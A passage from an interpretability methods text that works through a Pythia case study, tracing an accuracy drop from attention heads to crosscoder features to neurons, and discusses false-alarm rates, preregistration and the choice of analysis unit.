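The team trains a crosscoder on the residual stream that enters layer 6, at checkpoints 11, 12 and 20. One feature has almost no norm at checkpoint 11 and a large norm at the other two. In the scripts, it responds to the name of a character who is about to speak again, and in the test prompts, it responds to the second "John". This makes sense because an earlier mention of a name in a script is no reason to avoid it.

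A standard crosscoder can make a shared feature look new, so the team uses BatchTopK and checks whether the feature could also explain activations at checkpoint 11. They also retrain the crosscoder with other seeds to see whether the feature reappears. When they then subtract the feature from the stream at checkpoint 12, accuracy rises to 89%. Subtracting other features of similar size and frequency has no effect.

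#### From features to neurons

The six MLP blocks before layer 6 contain 18,432 neurons. The team uses an attribution method such as RelP on the search prompts to rank these neurons at checkpoint 12 by how much they contribute to the new feature. It then restores the weights of the top 30 from checkpoint 11. Accuracy on the test prompts rises to 88%, while restoring 30 random neurons from the same blocks has no effect.

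| Level | Checkpoints | Intervention at checkpoint 12 | Accuracy | Share of the fall reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and trajectory | all 20 | none | 78% | 0% |
| Heads | 11 and 12 | give four heads their earlier outputs | 92% | 82% |
| Features | 11, 12 and 20 | subtract one feature | 89% | 65% |
| Neurons | 12, with weights from 11 | restore the weights of 30 neurons | 88% | 59% |

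#### When to stop

The team fixes its stopping rule in advance. It goes down a level only if the intervention at the current level reverses at least half of the fall and clearly outperforms its control, and only if the team has a question it cannot answer at the current level. If an intervention fails, the team reports the last level whose intervention passed.

If the team only wants to know which training data caused the problem, it can stop at the feature. It can then restart training from checkpoint 11 with the characters' names removed from the scripts and see whether accuracy stays near 95%. It needs to look at the neurons only if it wants to repair the model without retraining.

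A further control helps if the model has also become worse at something else, such as subject-verb agreement. He et al. describe a standard of evidence from brain research called a double dissociation. Suppose that restoring the four heads' outputs repairs indirect objects but not agreement, while restoring a certain MLP block does the reverse. The two problems then probably have separate causes. If the team had tested only the heads, it would have had more trouble ruling out a shared cause.

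Finally, the team analyzes the two runs it set aside. Accuracy may fall at checkpoint 9 in one and 14 in the other, so the team compares the runs at the point where accuracy falls rather than at the same step. Suppose the interventions on heads and features work in both runs, but intervening on the 30 neurons works in only one. The team can then claim that this kind of fine-tuning weakens the S-inhibition signal through a new feature, but that the list of neurons is specific to particular runs. All three runs started from the same pretrained model, so the team does not know what would happen in a model pretrained from another seed.

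### The cost of starting with neurons

The team could have skipped the first steps and tested every neuron for a change. At a 5% false-positive rate, testing all 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160m would produce about 1,843 false alarms on average at each checkpoint if nothing had changed. Testing the 144 heads would produce about 7. These averages hold even if the units are correlated.

Real changes would be hard to find among so many false alarms. Suppose 200 neurons have really changed and the test detects 80% of them. The team would then have 160 correct detections and about 1,833 false ones, so only 8% of the neurons on its list would have really changed. If 10 heads had changed and the test detected 8, there would be about 7 false alarms, and just over half of the heads on the list would have really changed.

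A stricter threshold removes most false alarms. The team can keep the chance of any false alarm at a checkpoint below 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of tests and using the result as the error rate for each test. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a neuron has to change by about 4.8 standard errors to count as changed, and a head by about 3.6. For effects of equal size, detecting 80% of real changes takes about 65% more data with neurons than with heads.

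This is feasible, so the number of tests is not a decisive argument against using neurons. Small effects are a larger problem, because a single neuron usually contributes less to a behaviour than a whole head, and halving the size of an effect quadruples the data needed to detect it.

Working down one level at a time avoids much of this problem. In the worked example, the team used attribution to rank 18,432 neurons but ran only one test on the 30 it selected. It used different prompts for selection and testing, so the size of the search could not inflate the result.

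### When two scales give different answers

The multi-level approach works best if a change at a coarse level reliably points to changes at finer ones. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, found a case in which it did not. They studied how well the recent changes in a model's weights predict the next ones. For a group of weights, they took the change $\Delta$ over the next five checkpoints and measured how much of it lies outside the space spanned by the last five updates:

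$$\mathrm{FRR} = \frac{\lVert (I-P)\,\Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $P$ projects onto that space, and FRR stands for future residual ratio. If the recent updates span the first two of three axes and the next change is (3, 0, 4), the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. A low ratio means the group keeps moving mostly within the space spanned by its recent updates.

Wang and colleagues grouped the attention weights of Pythia models at two scales, heads and rows. Each head-level group held one head's query, key or value weights, while each row-level group held the weights that compute a single coordinate of a query, key or value.

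In Pythia-70M, the heads were more predictable than chance mainly at the start of training, and this predictability largely disappeared around step 20,000. Predictable rows were rare at first and became common later. At step 84,000, 42% of the rows in layer 4 had a ratio below 0.7. In eight of eleven layers in Pythia-410M, the head-scale measure reached its low point before predictable rows appeared, but in the other three the rows appeared first. A researcher who looked at rows only where heads were predictable could have missed most of the later activity in the rows.

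Part of the disagreement comes from how chance is defined. Wang and colleagues compared each head-scale group with random groups of the same size, made by reshuffling weights. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the number of groups that counted as predictable fell from 51 to 3 because the threshold set by these random groups fell from 0.9937 to 0.7201. The median ratio of the real groups barely changed, from 0.9959 to 0.9952. At one later checkpoint, large, coordinated movements across heads by about 1% of the weights dominated the reshuffled groups, which suggests why the threshold fell.

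The ratio expected by chance also depends on the size of the group. For a change in a random direction, it is about $\sqrt{(D-5)/D}$ in a group of $D$ weights, which gives 0.83 for 16 weights and 0.995 for the 512 weights in a row of Pythia-70M. A small group is therefore much more likely to pass the same threshold by chance.

This evidence is limited because it comes from a single training run per model size, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about mechanisms. Weights can also move predictably without changing what the model does. But researchers who measured function found a similar mismatch in Pythia, where induction heads formed long before most induction features did. When a coarse measure stops changing, researchers shouldn't assume that finer-scale changes have stopped too. They should also report the raw measurement next to the chance level, so that readers can see which of the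 two moved.

### Choosing the level after seeing the results

A researcher who can choose among several levels is more likely to find one where a result looks stable by chance. For example, testing five units with four measures of stability takes 20 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the researcher reports only the successful test, readers won't know about the other 19.

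The remedy is to fix the unit, the matching rule and the null in advance, along with the details of the intervention, including how to corrupt the input and which metric to use. Researchers should then confirm the result on seeds they didn't use in the search. If chance alone would produce a success in 5% of seeds, two independent seeds would both succeed by chance only 0.25% of the time.

This is compatible with treating the unit as a hypothesis and revising it as evidence comes in, provided researchers revise freely in one set of runs and confirm in another. Biderman and colleagues give an example from research on memorisation, in which Pythia's developers predicted, before running the experiment, that models would be more likely to memorise data from late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods found one. Biderman and colleagues present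 this as good scientific practice, and the advance prediction makes the result more convincing. However, refining a method until it confirms a hypothesis is safe only if the final test uses new data.

Fixing the null in advance doesn't guarantee a stable threshold. Wang and colleagues computed the chance level the same way at steps 19,000 and 20,000 but got very different thresholds.

### Rare and small mechanisms

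Screening from the top can also miss a mechanism that affects few inputs. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 10% on 2 prompts in 1,000 and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, far too little to notice with 1,000 prompts. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in practice. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which become visible only when researchers calculate the loss separately for different types of example.

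Splitting the behavioural score in this way is therefore a cheap first defence, but researchers have to know roughly which types of example to separate. A random sample of fine units doesn't depend on such guesses. If a mechanism uses $m$ of a model's $N$ neurons, a random sample of $n$ neurons includes at least one of them with a probability of about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

In Pythia-160m, a random sample of 500 neurons has a 93% chance of including at least one neuron from a 200-neuron mechanism. Testing each sampled neuron at a 5% false-positive rate would also produce about 25 false alarms, and retesting the flagged neurons on new data would reduce that to about one.

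For a mechanism with 10 neurons, the chance falls to 13%, and reaching 95% would take a sample of about 9,500 neurons, a quarter of the model's neurons. The test prompts would also have to activate the mechanism. Random sampling is a good check for mechanisms that involve many neurons, but neither random sampling nor coarse screening can rule out a very small one.

### Whether one good basis would be enough

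Combining levels would be less necessary if researchers had a single set of fine-grained units that were faithful, easy to understand and easy to find again, and that they could follow from start to finish. Searching for such a set is reasonable, but the candidates still differ widely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

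*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a model's activation space into learned subspaces. Many of these seem to correspond to variables that can each take many values. The paper argues that subspaces are better units for circuits than single features, because a connection between two variables can describe what the model does on many inputs. But the method started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so it could not isolate variables that need only a few dimensions, such as sentiment. Some of the smaller subspaces also had no clear interpretation.

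McCoy and colleagues instead propose combinations of fillers and roles as a network's basic units. They warn that an analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong units. This is a reason to look for the right basis and, until researchers agree on one, to check results with more than one kind of unit.

A good basis would shorten the worked example. If the team could follow reliable features through all 20 checkpoints, it might go straight from the fall in accuracy to the new feature without analysing the heads. It would still want a behavioural score to decide where to look, since a basis with tens of thousands of units would produce as many false alarms as neurons do. It would also need a description of the algorithm, because a list of features does not show how the model uses them.
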